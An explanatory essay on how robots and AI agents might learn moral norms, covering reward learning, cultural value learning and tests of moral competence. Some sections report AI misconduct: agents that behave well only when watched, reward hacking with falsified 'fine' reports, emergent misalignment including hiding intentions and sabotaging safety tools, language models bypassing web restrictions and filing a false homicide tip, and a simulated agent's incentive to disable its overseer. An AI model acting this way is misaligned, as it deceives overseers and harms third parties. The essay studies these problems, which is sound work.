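In the 2020 study, Malle and colleagues wanted to find out which norms a robot should start with. They showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library and a beach, and asked some what one should do there and others what one must not do. Of the 80 most common prescriptions, 70 came up for only one of the eight scenes, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. A robot would therefore need to recognise where it is to identify what people expect. Malle and colleagues propose that people then correct the program's suggestions in a game, and later in virtual reality, before the program controls a physical robot.

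### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

A robot that watches people has far more to learn from than one that relies on being scolded, but it has to decide what to conclude from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring which rewards would explain that behaviour.

A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the more rewarding option. In a simple choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward:

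probability of an action ∝ e^(reward)

If a family leaves saved food alone on 95% of evenings and throws it away on 5%, leaving it is 19 times as likely as throwing it away. The reward for leaving it must then be higher by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. In a complicated task, the learner starts with a guess at the rewards, trains a policy on them and compares the policy's behavior with what people did. It raises the reward for situations that people reach more often than the policy does, lowers it for those they reach less often, and repeats.

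The method infers value from frequency, so it is poor at distinguishing norms from other habits. If 95% of the family's coffees have milk, the inferred advantage of milk is also 2.9. The number also doesn't show whether the family leaves the food to be considerate or because they fear the grandmother.

Sripada argues that a reward learner must take its reward function as given. Inverse learning partly answers this argument, because an inverse learner acquires its reward function by trying to match the people it observes. But a designer gave it the aim of matching them.

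### An onion for the other cook

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether software agents could learn a group's altruism in this way. They were partly inspired by an earlier finding that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than children from other cultures (I-LABS, *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*). For the new study, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino.

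They played a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. Each participant controlled a cook who earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The left cook had onions close to the stove, while the right cook had to walk much further. The left cook could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make soup. Participants did not know that the other cook was a program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

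In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the published statistics imply that group membership explained only about 4% of the variation between individuals. The groups also differed in other ways, including gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour.

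In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, and half played with a program that gave them onions. In the third round, back on the easier side, those who had received onions shared about twice as much as they had at first, while the others hardly changed. A minute of being helped could therefore change how altruistic the agents would learn to be.

The researchers trained the agents on recordings from the first round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. In 476 of these, the participant left the onion on the bridge. On a scale where an onion in the agent's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the agent trained on White participants.

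The cake robot's −0.125 is a prediction of what will happen to the robot, whereas these numbers concern another cook's situation. An agent that values the other cook having an onion will share one even if nobody thanks it. The agent acquired this value by conforming to a group's average behaviour. Because the value concerns someone else, it is still a step towards what the reasons view requires, though the agent has no idea why an onion matters to a cook.

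The learned values carried over to six new kitchen layouts without further training, and the agent trained on Latino participants favoured sharing more in all six. Oliveira and colleagues then tested the agents in a different game. Each trained agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units at each step, and the trained agent receives a larger salary. At each of 100 steps, it can keep its money or donate 1 unit. The researchers kept the learned values but replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and added a penalty of −1 for running out of money. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. Both trained agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the other player had run out.

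The learned values determine how much risk an agent will take for someone else. Running out of money for one step reduces its reward by about 2, because it loses the 1 for having money and also receives the penalty. When a donation would keep the other agent supplied for one extra step, the agent with a value of 0.27 should donate if this raises its own risk of a step without money by less than 13.5 percentage points. The agent with a value of 0.08 should donate only if the increase is below 4 points.

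This is less impressive as moral generalisation than it looks, because people did the hardest part, which was deciding that money in the new game was equivalent to onions in the old one. Nobody tested whether Latino participants would also donate more than White participants. Oliveira and colleagues mention one reason for doubt, which is that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests in a University of Washington report (2025) that a company could train a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. The report adds that the method still needs testing with more cultural groups and with competing values.

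### How far a norm reaches

A robot in a home would have to infer how widely a norm applies, often from a few examples. Nichols's survey of moral learning includes one possible method, the size principle. If every example fits a narrow rule, the narrow rule becomes more probable than a broad one that also fits, because examples of the broad rule would probably have been more varied.

Suppose people have scolded the robot three times for throwing away saved food, and each time the food belonged to one of the family's four members. The rule might protect only the family's food, or it might protect the food of all 12 people who regularly eat in the house, including a cleaner. If the scoldings are a random sample of the cases that the rule covers, and everyone saves food equally often, then

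probability of the examples = (1 / number of people protected)^(number of examples)

The probability of the scoldings is 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/1,728 under the broad rule, so they are 27 times as likely under the narrow one. A robot that initially considered the two rules equally likely would now be about 96% sure that only the family's food matters. One scolding over the cleaner's sandwich would rule out the narrow rule.

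The calculation depends on how the examples came about. If only the family leaves food on the table, the scoldings must have been about the family's food, so both rules remain equally likely. A robot that overlooked this would conclude that the cleaner's food didn't matter, although nobody had taught it that.

The same reasoning applies to what a norm requires. Nichols distinguishes between things people shouldn't do and things they must stop others from doing. If the robot were scolded only for throwing food away itself, the size principle would favour the narrower rule, and the robot might not stop a visitor from throwing the cake away.

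### Acceptable behaviour in different places

Rolf, Crook and Steil (2019), in *From social interaction to ethical AI*, would leave aside whether any of this is morality. They propose that robots should aim for socially acceptable behaviour instead of an ethical ideal. In their view, researchers have spent too long on dilemmas that even people can't agree about. The summary of a talk with the same title (University of Oxford, 2019) gives a practical reason for a new approach. Designers can ensure that a conventional machine meets ethical standards, but they can't vet a machine the same way if it keeps learning from people after its release.

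Rolf and colleagues suggest giving robots "needs" to connect rewards with goals. A robot that needs approval, for instance, might adopt the goal of finding out whose cake it is before anyone has to scold the robot. The proposal fits the behavioural view and sets a reasonable target for a robot that clears tables.

But what is acceptable differs from place to place, and robots that run on language models may not adapt. Ng and Kasneci tested this in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (June 2026) by giving language models written scenarios, without using physical robots. They compared the responses with data from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people made some 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

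Ng and Kasneci asked whom a robot should help first, rather than whom it should spare. The robot might have to choose between three distressed dementia patients and one, between a child and a grandparent, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient. They wrote nine scenarios and presented them to four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. With four kinds of prompt and 100 repetitions, this produced 57,600 decisions.

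The audit asked whether the models' preferences varied between countries in the same order as people's. Americans, for example, had a fairly strong preference for sparing the larger group, while the Japanese preference was the weakest of 117 countries. A well-calibrated model should therefore help the larger group more often in the American version. The measure was

τ = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

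A τ (tau) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that right and wrong orderings cancel out. Over 864 pairs, τ was 0.086. The best model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. When the choice was between a larger and a smaller group, nearly half of the results showed no difference between countries. By a stricter measure, about 31% of the results in English and 32% in Spanish were well calibrated, compared with 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese.

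Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes made its results worse, and only prompts with examples of local tendencies helped consistently. The models were old, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. Training may also work better than prompting. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had language models role-play social situations from different cultures and then trained them on the conversations, which brought several models closer to those cultures' values.

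Closer agreement with people's preferences would not necessarily be a moral improvement. In every country in the audit's comparison, people on balance preferred to spare those of higher status. A model with a perfect τ would favour the chief executive over the homeless patient most strongly where that preference was strongest. Ng and Kasneci treat the benchmark as a description of what people prefer, not a standard of what is right, and they want audits to supplement rights-based constraints.

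People can also fit a robot to its surroundings by adjusting its character. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a care robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident puts off one reminder, acknowledges the next, and still doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, only record it, or remind the resident again.

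One of the robot's rules requires it to report the resident in this situation. Three settings make up its character: the weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, the weight it gives to their wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. The robot may break a rule only if doing so fits this character and the stored judgements of an experienced care practitioner support it. A higher autonomy setting makes the robot more likely to break a rule to respect the resident's autonomy, so it might only record the missed dose.

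A care home could check these settings more easily than behaviour learned from thousands of rewards. Ramanayake and Nallur also argue that learning alone can't guarantee ethical behaviour, because a system that only learns has no definition of what is ethical. But adjustable settings leave that definition to whoever controls them, so staff who found residents' refusals inconvenient could lower the autonomy setting.

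### A robot raised in an unjust community

Suppose the family in the cake example has a live-in cleaner and sees nothing wrong with throwing away food she is saving. The robot throws away her sandwich, receives +5 for clearing the plate, and is not scolded. After enough repetitions, its estimate of the reward settles at 5 and its prediction error falls to zero, so its learning rule makes no further corrections. As the robot gets better at following this household's norms, it therefore treats the cleaner unjustly more reliably.

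Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could learn prejudice from its community, as children acquire racial biases by watching adults. In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), Bertram Malle holds that a robot should obviously learn the norms of its community, as a newborn should. The comparison doesn't remove the risk of learning prejudice, because a newborn in an unjust community may grow up unjust too. Supporters of the developmental view can reply that people with bad values still have values, but this means that an upbringing could give a robot values of its own without making them good.

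Designers could set limits on conduct that learning cannot change. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what a system learns from and what it does, to block behaviour that is discriminatory or that violates the society's laws or principles. The behavioural view can accept such limits, since the cleaner would keep her sandwich. The developmental view can accept them too, as it accepts laws that restrain badly brought-up adults, though the robot would not have learned them as values. Supporters of the reasons and feeling views may want the limits for safety, but would deny that a filter makes a robot morally aware. The limits also need a source that does not share the injustice, because if the law allows the family to treat the cleaner this way, a filter based on the law will allow it too.

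Teachers from several communities might correct one another's faults. If this family throws away a cleaner's saved food 90% of the time and two other households do so 5% of the time, the average is about 33%, and a robot that followed the majority would leave the sandwich. This fits the developmental view well, because people often begin to question the rules they grew up with when they see how others live. It is also compatible with the behavioural view if the resulting behaviour is good. But averaging can't remove an injustice that all the communities share, such as a preference for people of high status, and it could erase a good norm that only one of them has. On the reasons view, agreement between communities doesn't explain why an act is wrong, although disagreement might prompt a robot to look for an explanation. Adding teachers is consistent with the feeling view, but it would not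 make a robot care about the cleaner.

The reasons view requires a robot that can criticise a norm it has learned, and the family's own teaching might make this possible. If the caregiver has explained that someone is looking forward to the cake, the robot could notice that the family's treatment of the cleaner's sandwich conflicts with that reason. A robot that learned only from rewards would find no conflict, because its predictions of −10 for the cake and +5 for the sandwich would both be correct.

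Even if a robot noticed the conflict, it could criticise the norm only if it were able to conclude that its teachers were wrong. Malle and colleagues propose that a robot settle conflicts between norms by how strongly people demand each one, but in this house nobody demands anything on the cleaner's behalf. Dargasz's agent would do no better, because it can't question its judge.

On the feeling view, criticism of a norm can begin with sympathy. A robot that minded the cleaner's disappointment would have a reason to object to the norm, whatever the family approved of. But people who are moved by their own child's tears may be indifferent to a servant's, so sympathy can be as narrow as the norm it is supposed to correct. On the developmental view, criticism can be a later stage of growing up, like that of Minsky's child who learns to praise and censure itself. Even preschool children judge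 hitting to be wrong whether or not there is a rule against it.

Criticism of norms is hardest to reconcile with the behavioural view, because a robot that can reject a bad norm may also reject a good one, and its owners couldn't be sure in advance which it would do. They might still accept a robot that raised doubts without acting on them. Before clearing the plate, for example, it could ask the cleaner whether she had finished with her sandwich.

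## Whether trained values hold in new situations and without a teacher

In the original cake example, the robot was scolded every time it cleared the plate, but real caregivers are not always present. If training has taught the robot only to avoid punishment, its behavior should change when it no longer expects punishment.

### When the caregiver is out

Suppose the robot can tell whether the caregiver is at home, and nobody scolds it when the caregiver is out. It then learns two estimates for taking the cake. The estimate for evenings with the caregiver still approaches −4. Without scolding, the estimate for evenings alone rises to 2.5 after the first attempt and 3.75 after the second, and approaches +5. Leaving the cake is worth 0 either way, so the robot leaves it when the caregiver is at home and takes it when alone.

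A robot with worse perception would behave better. If it can't tell the two kinds of evening apart, both of them change the same estimate. When the caregiver is at home on a share q of evenings, the average comes to

value of taking the cake = 5 + q × 0.9 × (−10) = 5 − 9q

This is negative if q is more than 5/9, or about 56%. If the caregiver were home four evenings in five, the robot would usually leave the cake even when it was alone, and the family might think it had learned to respect the child's property. With a better camera, the robot could tell when it was alone and might start taking the cake, even though its rewards had not changed.

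### Avoidance that outlasts its teacher

Suppose the caregiver moves out for good, and the robot has only the single estimate of −0.125 from its three scoldings. Clearing the plate would now bring +5 and no punishment. But unless the robot explores, it will never clear the plate and so never learn that the punishment has stopped.

Exploration corrects this slowly. The first unpunished attempt lowers the robot's estimate for the deed from −0.125 to −1.5, because the robot still has an estimate of −8.75 for the moment after the deed and can correct that only by going through it. The second attempt raises the estimate for the deed to about −0.2, and the third to about 1.4. If the robot explores on 5% of evenings, three attempts take 60 evenings on average. If the manufacturer switches exploration off before selling the robot, the robot never stops avoiding the deed.

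This robot is still acting on an outdated prediction of punishment, although to a visitor it would seem to have internalised the norm. How long a robot keeps behaving well is therefore weak evidence of what it has learned.

### Reward hacking and wrong generalisation

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* gives an example from a small simulated world, in which a learner called the "child" can bring water to thirsty people or get more reward from a task of its own. After training, the child gained a new action, hiding, which brought a high reward and left the thirsty person without water but was always reported as "fine". A child that judged its actions by these reports hid at almost every step. Its actual rate of harm was 22 times the unavoidable minimum, while its reported rate was zero. A second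 child, which judged its actions by what happened to the thirsty person, caused only the unavoidable harm, although nobody had told it not to hide.

Even if the reward is sound, a learner can generalise wrongly by applying a rule that fits its training to a situation where the rule doesn't fit. In an early version of the same world, a child learned to look after two people by name, Anna and Béla. When a third person, Cili, arrived, the child failed in a quarter to a third of cases, though bringing her water took no new skill. A child that processed everyone in the same way did not have this problem.

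A caregiver's scolding is also a kind of report, since it depends on what the caregiver sees. A robot that learns only from scoldings is open to both reward hacking and wrong generalisation. Better evidence about the child would help against hacking, and more varied examples would help against wrong generalisation.

### Ranked norms and trolleys

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 variations on the trolley problem in small grid worlds to test how standard learners handle conflicting norms. A simulated robot has to reach a goal square, and on the way it can pull levers or push people, animals and other robots. It typically receives +100 for reaching the goal, −1 for every step and −100 if a trolley hits it, regardless of what happens to anyone else.

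A separate score measures moral conduct. The designer ranks the norms, and each norm gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well the robot kept it. The total is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has the weight

weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. With β at 0.01 and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

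In one task, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it diverts the trolley, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. The norms are to avoid harming anyone directly and to keep deaths low. The scores depend almost entirely on which comes first:

| Option | Score with direct harm ranked first | Score with deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
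| Divert the trolley | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, a robot that lets five people die still scores 0.995, so a high score can hide a great deal.

Rosen and colleagues report 14 combinations of ranking and task. A learner trained only on the task reward scored lower than a robot moving at random in 12 of them. It protected people poorly, though it protected itself well because it lost 100 points when hit. A second learner, whose method was meant to keep moral violations below a set limit by adjusting the penalty for them during training, scored lower than random movement in 13 of the 14. Another constrained method, which limits how far each update can change the policy, beat random movement in 12. The best learner in every case simply had a penalty for moral violations subtracted from its reward, and it scored between 0.786 and 0.996.

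That last result is encouraging for anyone who can write the right norms into the reward. But the penalty came from the same ranking as the score, and the simulator reported every violation. The experiment shows that a learner can follow a ranking while someone enforces it, and a caregiver who goes out can't enforce it. If training continued on the task reward alone, the best learner would be in the same position as the one that protected itself.

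### Rewarding moral actions or moral reasoning

Language models can be used to test whether trained values carry over to a different setting without rewards. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained several models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the game that Tennant and colleagues had used for their moral rewards. Some models received an extra reward for moral actions and others for moral reasoning, which a second language model graded from 0 to 4, partly on whether the reasoning matched the action.

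In a test unrelated to the game, the models read short stories about matters such as corruption and loyalty, and chose one of four actions. Each action had a score between 0 and 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, so lower was better. Singh also pressured the models with instructions to set morality aside, some of which gave them a role to play. The largest comparison used the model Gemma-2-27B, with 205 stories and five repetitions. Except where the table shows otherwise, the trained models had faced similar pressure in a quarter of their training rounds.

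| Extra reward in training | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Random numbers, no pressure in training | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Both moral rewards made the model much harder to corrupt, but random rewards did not, so practice at facing pressure can't explain the improvement. Rewarding reasoning worked slightly better than rewarding actions in this comparison. In a smaller comparison without pressure in training, the two were nearly equal (0.031 and 0.032), and with a smaller Gemma model rewarding actions did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Singh's results therefore don't show which is better to reward.

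These results also leave some doubt about what the models learned. The untrained model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so few of its actions could earn the moral reward. Only 10 of 3,040 responses qualified, and it is hard to see how so few rewards could have such a large effect. Singh did not test, for comparison, an equally rare reward with no moral content. The model that graded the reasoning may have been biased, and nobody checked its grades against human judgements. Both kinds of moral training also lowered accuracy on a standard set of moral questions from 78% to about 67%.

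Pressure to play a named fictional character still worked on the trained models, raising the score from 0.045 to 0.167 in those trained on reasoning and from 0.041 to 0.197 in those trained on actions. This evidence comes from language models, but a household robot running on one might leave the cake alone all week, then throw it away when the child casts the robot as a villain in a game.

### How one bad habit spreads

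The cake robot stores each of its estimates as a separate number, so learning one bad habit can't change its estimates for other behaviour. If it learns to take cake when alone, its estimate for lying about having taken it stays the same. A language model stores what it has learned in shared weights, so training on one kind of behaviour can change others.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes a language model that learned to hack its rewards while being trained on real programming tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where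 it acted on its own. A family that judged a robot by talking to it could miss the same kind of misbehaviour.

In the same experiment, presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training stopped it from leading to wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. Apparently it matters whether the model learns that hacking is permitted or that it is wrong but rewarded. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour in another language model, GPT-4o. After training on examples of reward hacking, the model still scored 0% on the main test of misbehaviour. But an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active, and the paper reports some misbehaviour of other kinds.

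Habits can also pass between models. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites experiments in which a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picked up one of the teacher's traits, even when the outputs were only number sequences. This happened when the two models shared a starting point or already behaved alike. A company that used one robot's model to train the next could pass on a fault that nobody would find by reading the training data.

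### False tips and forbidden data

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes language models misbehaving on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

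In July, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model used a police department's form to say it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip ended up as spam, and no investigator received it.

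This looks more like wrong generalisation than reward hacking, because the model gained nothing obvious from the tip. A person who understood why the instructions banned destructive submissions would not need a separate rule about false evidence in a murder case. The workarounds are closer to the cake robot's problem, in which a reward for finishing the task outweighs everything else. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had blamed more serious incidents earlier that summer partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. But a single action rarely shows which part of a model's training produced it, so these incidents don't prove that reward was the cause.

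After the October report, Anthropic kept live internet access off in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It was relying on supervision, like that of a caregiver in the room.

How much of this applies to robots depends on what they run on. The estimates for watched and unwatched behavior follow from the learning rule, so they apply to any robot that learns values that way and can tell when it is alone. Bad habits spread only where weights are shared, so that risk applies mainly to robots built on large models. These robots usually get further training in movement, which might weaken a bad habit or leave it unchanged. A robot also has fewer chances to misbehave than software that can visit thousands of websites, but it can do physical damage that can't be undone.

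### Teaching care first

One response is to teach care early and then prevent later rewards from changing it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) argues that a machine has to be raised like a child before it can care for people like a mother. It uses a "mother" network to raise the child in the water world.

The designer sets the score for each outcome at 1 for no harm, 0.2 for letting a thirsty person's deadline pass, and 0 for giving someone poisoned water. The mother network teaches the child to grade each action by the worst harm that the action makes unavoidable. Suppose the water is poisoned and a thirsty person can wait only two more steps. If the child carries on with its own task, nobody is harmed yet, but it will not have time to replace the water and serve it, so that action gets 0.2. Replacing the water gets 1.

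When the child acts, a veto removes every action with a grade below 0.5, and the child chooses among the rest based on its own reward. If no action reaches 0.5, only those with the highest grade remain. The child's reward can train its choices but can't change the grades.

A fixed penalty for harm would not give the same protection as the veto, which holds however large the reward for the child's own task. The child receives a reward of 3 in thanks for serving someone. If the penalty for harm is c, the child prefers harm as soon as the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c, so even a penalty of 100 fails once that reward exceeds 103.

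How the mother intervenes also matters. When the child proposes something harmful, she does the right thing instead and the child earns nothing. If she only corrected mistakes and the child kept the reward for its own task, the child would gain by proposing harm whenever that reward was larger than the thanks for serving someone. In trials, a child taught the second way did not learn. A caregiver who guides a robot's gripper away from the cake should therefore make sure the robot doesn't also collect the reward for a cleared plate.

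The paper proves that the child will keep harm to the unavoidable minimum after the mother has gone, however large its own reward becomes, if four conditions hold:

- the grades are within 0.1 of the correct ones
- the child correctly predicts what its actions can lead to
- the description of each situation includes everything that matters to the grade
- later learning can't tamper with the grades or the veto

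In a test planned in advance, the mother left after 16 updates, two new people arrived, and the reward for the child's own task rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the child caused only unavoidable harm.

The protection can tolerate some bad influence. If a share f of later teaching always insists that everything is fine, the grade for leaving someone thirsty moves towards

(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1

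This reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. In the trials, a share of 0.35 did no damage in 1,500 updates, while a share of 0.40 broke the guarantee after 27 updates.

Other results were less reassuring. A separate test, also planned in advance, failed. In one of its five runs, a child that had learned only about immediate harm kept leaving people thirsty when it could have helped. When the researcher removed the veto, three of the five children were still giving people poisoned water at the end of the first phase without the mother, even though their grades were correct. A child that could switch off its mother during its upbringing had an incentive to do so once the reward for its own task exceeded about 3.7.

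The proof can also fail in new situations. The designer supplies the 27 kinds of action in context that the child recognises, and they are defined on the assumption that only one person is thirsty at a time. When two people are thirsty and two steps remain, the child has to start serving at once, but its old grades still allow it to spend a step on its own task. A robot in a kitchen would first have to work out what kind of situation it was in from its cameras, which the child never had to do.

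### If the early lesson was wrong

Protecting a child's grades from later reward can also prevent them from being corrected. In another trial, the mother taught a rule that was too cautious in one place and had a gap in another. A child with frozen grades kept both faults, while one that kept learning, but only from what happened to the thirsty people, corrected both. A third child also let its own reward affect the grades. It corrected the excessive caution, which had reduced its reward, but exploited the gap in four runs out of five.

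Under the safest arrangement, the robot would therefore keep learning, but only from the people affected. But the version with the strongest guarantees checks each update against a fixed set of judgements, so it also preserves any mistakes in that set. The paper leaves open whether one learning rule could both correct mistakes and guarantee good conduct without an outside check.

In the household that throws away the cleaner's sandwich, the injustice would become permanent if the robot's scale of harm left out the cleaner. No evidence of the cleaner's disappointment could correct it, because that disappointment would not count as harm. The designer would have to include the cleaner in the scale before the robot's upbringing began.

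### What would count as internalisation

A robot that leaves the cake alone while the caregiver is away has not necessarily internalised the norm, because an outdated estimate can produce the same behaviour. A second test, in which the caregiver is at home but the child has told the robot that anyone may throw the cake away, helps distinguish the two. The table compares four robots that have all learned to leave the cake alone when the caregiver is present.

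| What the robot relies on | Caregiver away, child still wants the cake | Caregiver home, child no longer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates for watched and alone | Clears the plate | Leaves it |
| One outdated estimate | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| An accurate forecast of scoldings | Clears the plate | Clears the plate |
| An internalised norm about saved food | Leaves it | Clears the plate |

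Only the last robot's behaviour follows the child's interest in both tests. The result would be stronger if engineers had checked that the robot predicted no punishment in the first test, if it still left the cake when the reward for clearing a plate was 50 instead of 5, and if it treated a guest's sandwich the same way without more scolding.

The child in the water world would probably pass a version of both tests, because its grades depend on the thirsty person and not on whether the mother is there. But it would pass partly because of a veto that its learning can't change. The paper has no general result on whether the child would keep that veto if it could remove it.

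## Whether tests can tell moral understanding from trained behaviour

A robot can pass every test of conduct its makers devise and still leave the cake alone for the wrong reason. Asking it to explain itself doesn't settle the matter. Developers train language models on text that includes many explanations of why it is wrong to take what someone else is saving, so a robot running on such a model can give that explanation whether or not the reasoning affects what its gripper does. A useful test has to put the robot in situations where one that only imitates moral reasoning would behave differently from one that follows it.

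### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for such tests in the journal *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, explains that the plan separates moral performance from moral competence. A language model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, but it is competent only if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. May doubts that any present system is competent but thinks future ones might be.

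The distinction also matters to people who care only about conduct. Nobody can test in advance every case a model might face when allocating organs for transplant, and Haas and colleagues argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

Testers can mistake imitation for moral understanding, because language models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. A good answer to a famous dilemma may therefore be a remembered one. Haas and colleagues propose questions that are unlikely to appear in any training text and that invite the wrong association. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives their example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case looks like incest but has different ethical implications,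 so a model that condemned it as incest would probably be reacting to the resemblance.

Morality also involves many considerations at once, and a competent judge has to know which ones count. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary both kinds of detail in the same question. A model fails if its answer changes with the day of the week or stays the same when the surprise party is added.

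Models change their answers for bad reasons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect which one a model chose. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that the models' ratings then agreed less with people's, though the size of the drop varied between models. A test that uses only one wording can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

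The remaining difficulty is moral pluralism, which better test questions cannot remove. Communities disagree about the right answers, so Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. Even then, someone has to decide whose answers count. In the household that throws away the cleaner's sandwich, a tester who used the family's judgements as the answer key would give a fair robot a lower score.

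### Noticing what matters

People who write moral dilemmas usually do part of the reader's work by leaving out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, choosing words such as "steal", and ending with a question about what to do. A robot in a kitchen that sees twenty objects, including a plate of cake, gets no such help.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much difference this help makes to language models' performance. They used six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model was given short stories and asked to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and identify what further information would be useful. Twenty-two members of the public did the same tasks. The researchers then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people and asked which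 was better at each of the five tasks.

In this first experiment, the 12 stories came from earlier research, and one was Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz and the drug. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and every model did better on at least one. The analysis gave each model a score β (beta), with the human answers at 0:

probability that a rater prefers the model's answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

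GPT-4o scored highest for picking out relevant features, with 0.33, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removing morally loaded words and including irrelevant detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for picking out relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the human answers, while the other three models did about as well. The models were weak mainly at finding and weighing the relevant features, and none differed significantly from the human answers in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

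The researchers compared each model's first response to a story with the best of four to six human responses, so the human answers were better than a typical member of the public would give. The models therefore compare better with ordinary people than their success in the first experiment and failure in the second suggest. The second experiment also used new stories and mostly British raters, whereas most raters in the first were North American, so the buried details may not explain the whole change in results. Raters also saw no advantage in answers by professional philosophers, which suggests either that philosophers have no special skill here or that the raters could not recognise it.

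Newer models look better by a different measure. For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote rubrics listing the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Leading models' free-form answers earned only about 60–75% of the available score. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because nobody discussing a dilemma mentions every relevant point. Lazar had also worked on the study with the buried details. They had models write rubrics themselves for 100 cases, and another language model judged how much of the philosophers' content appeared in each model's rubrics.

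| Model | Score of its free answers | Content captured by its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The last two are small models, but their rubrics did almost as well as those of the large ones. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. But the task may also be too easy. The score depends only on whether each of the philosopher's points appears somewhere in the model's list, so a model could score well by making a long list.

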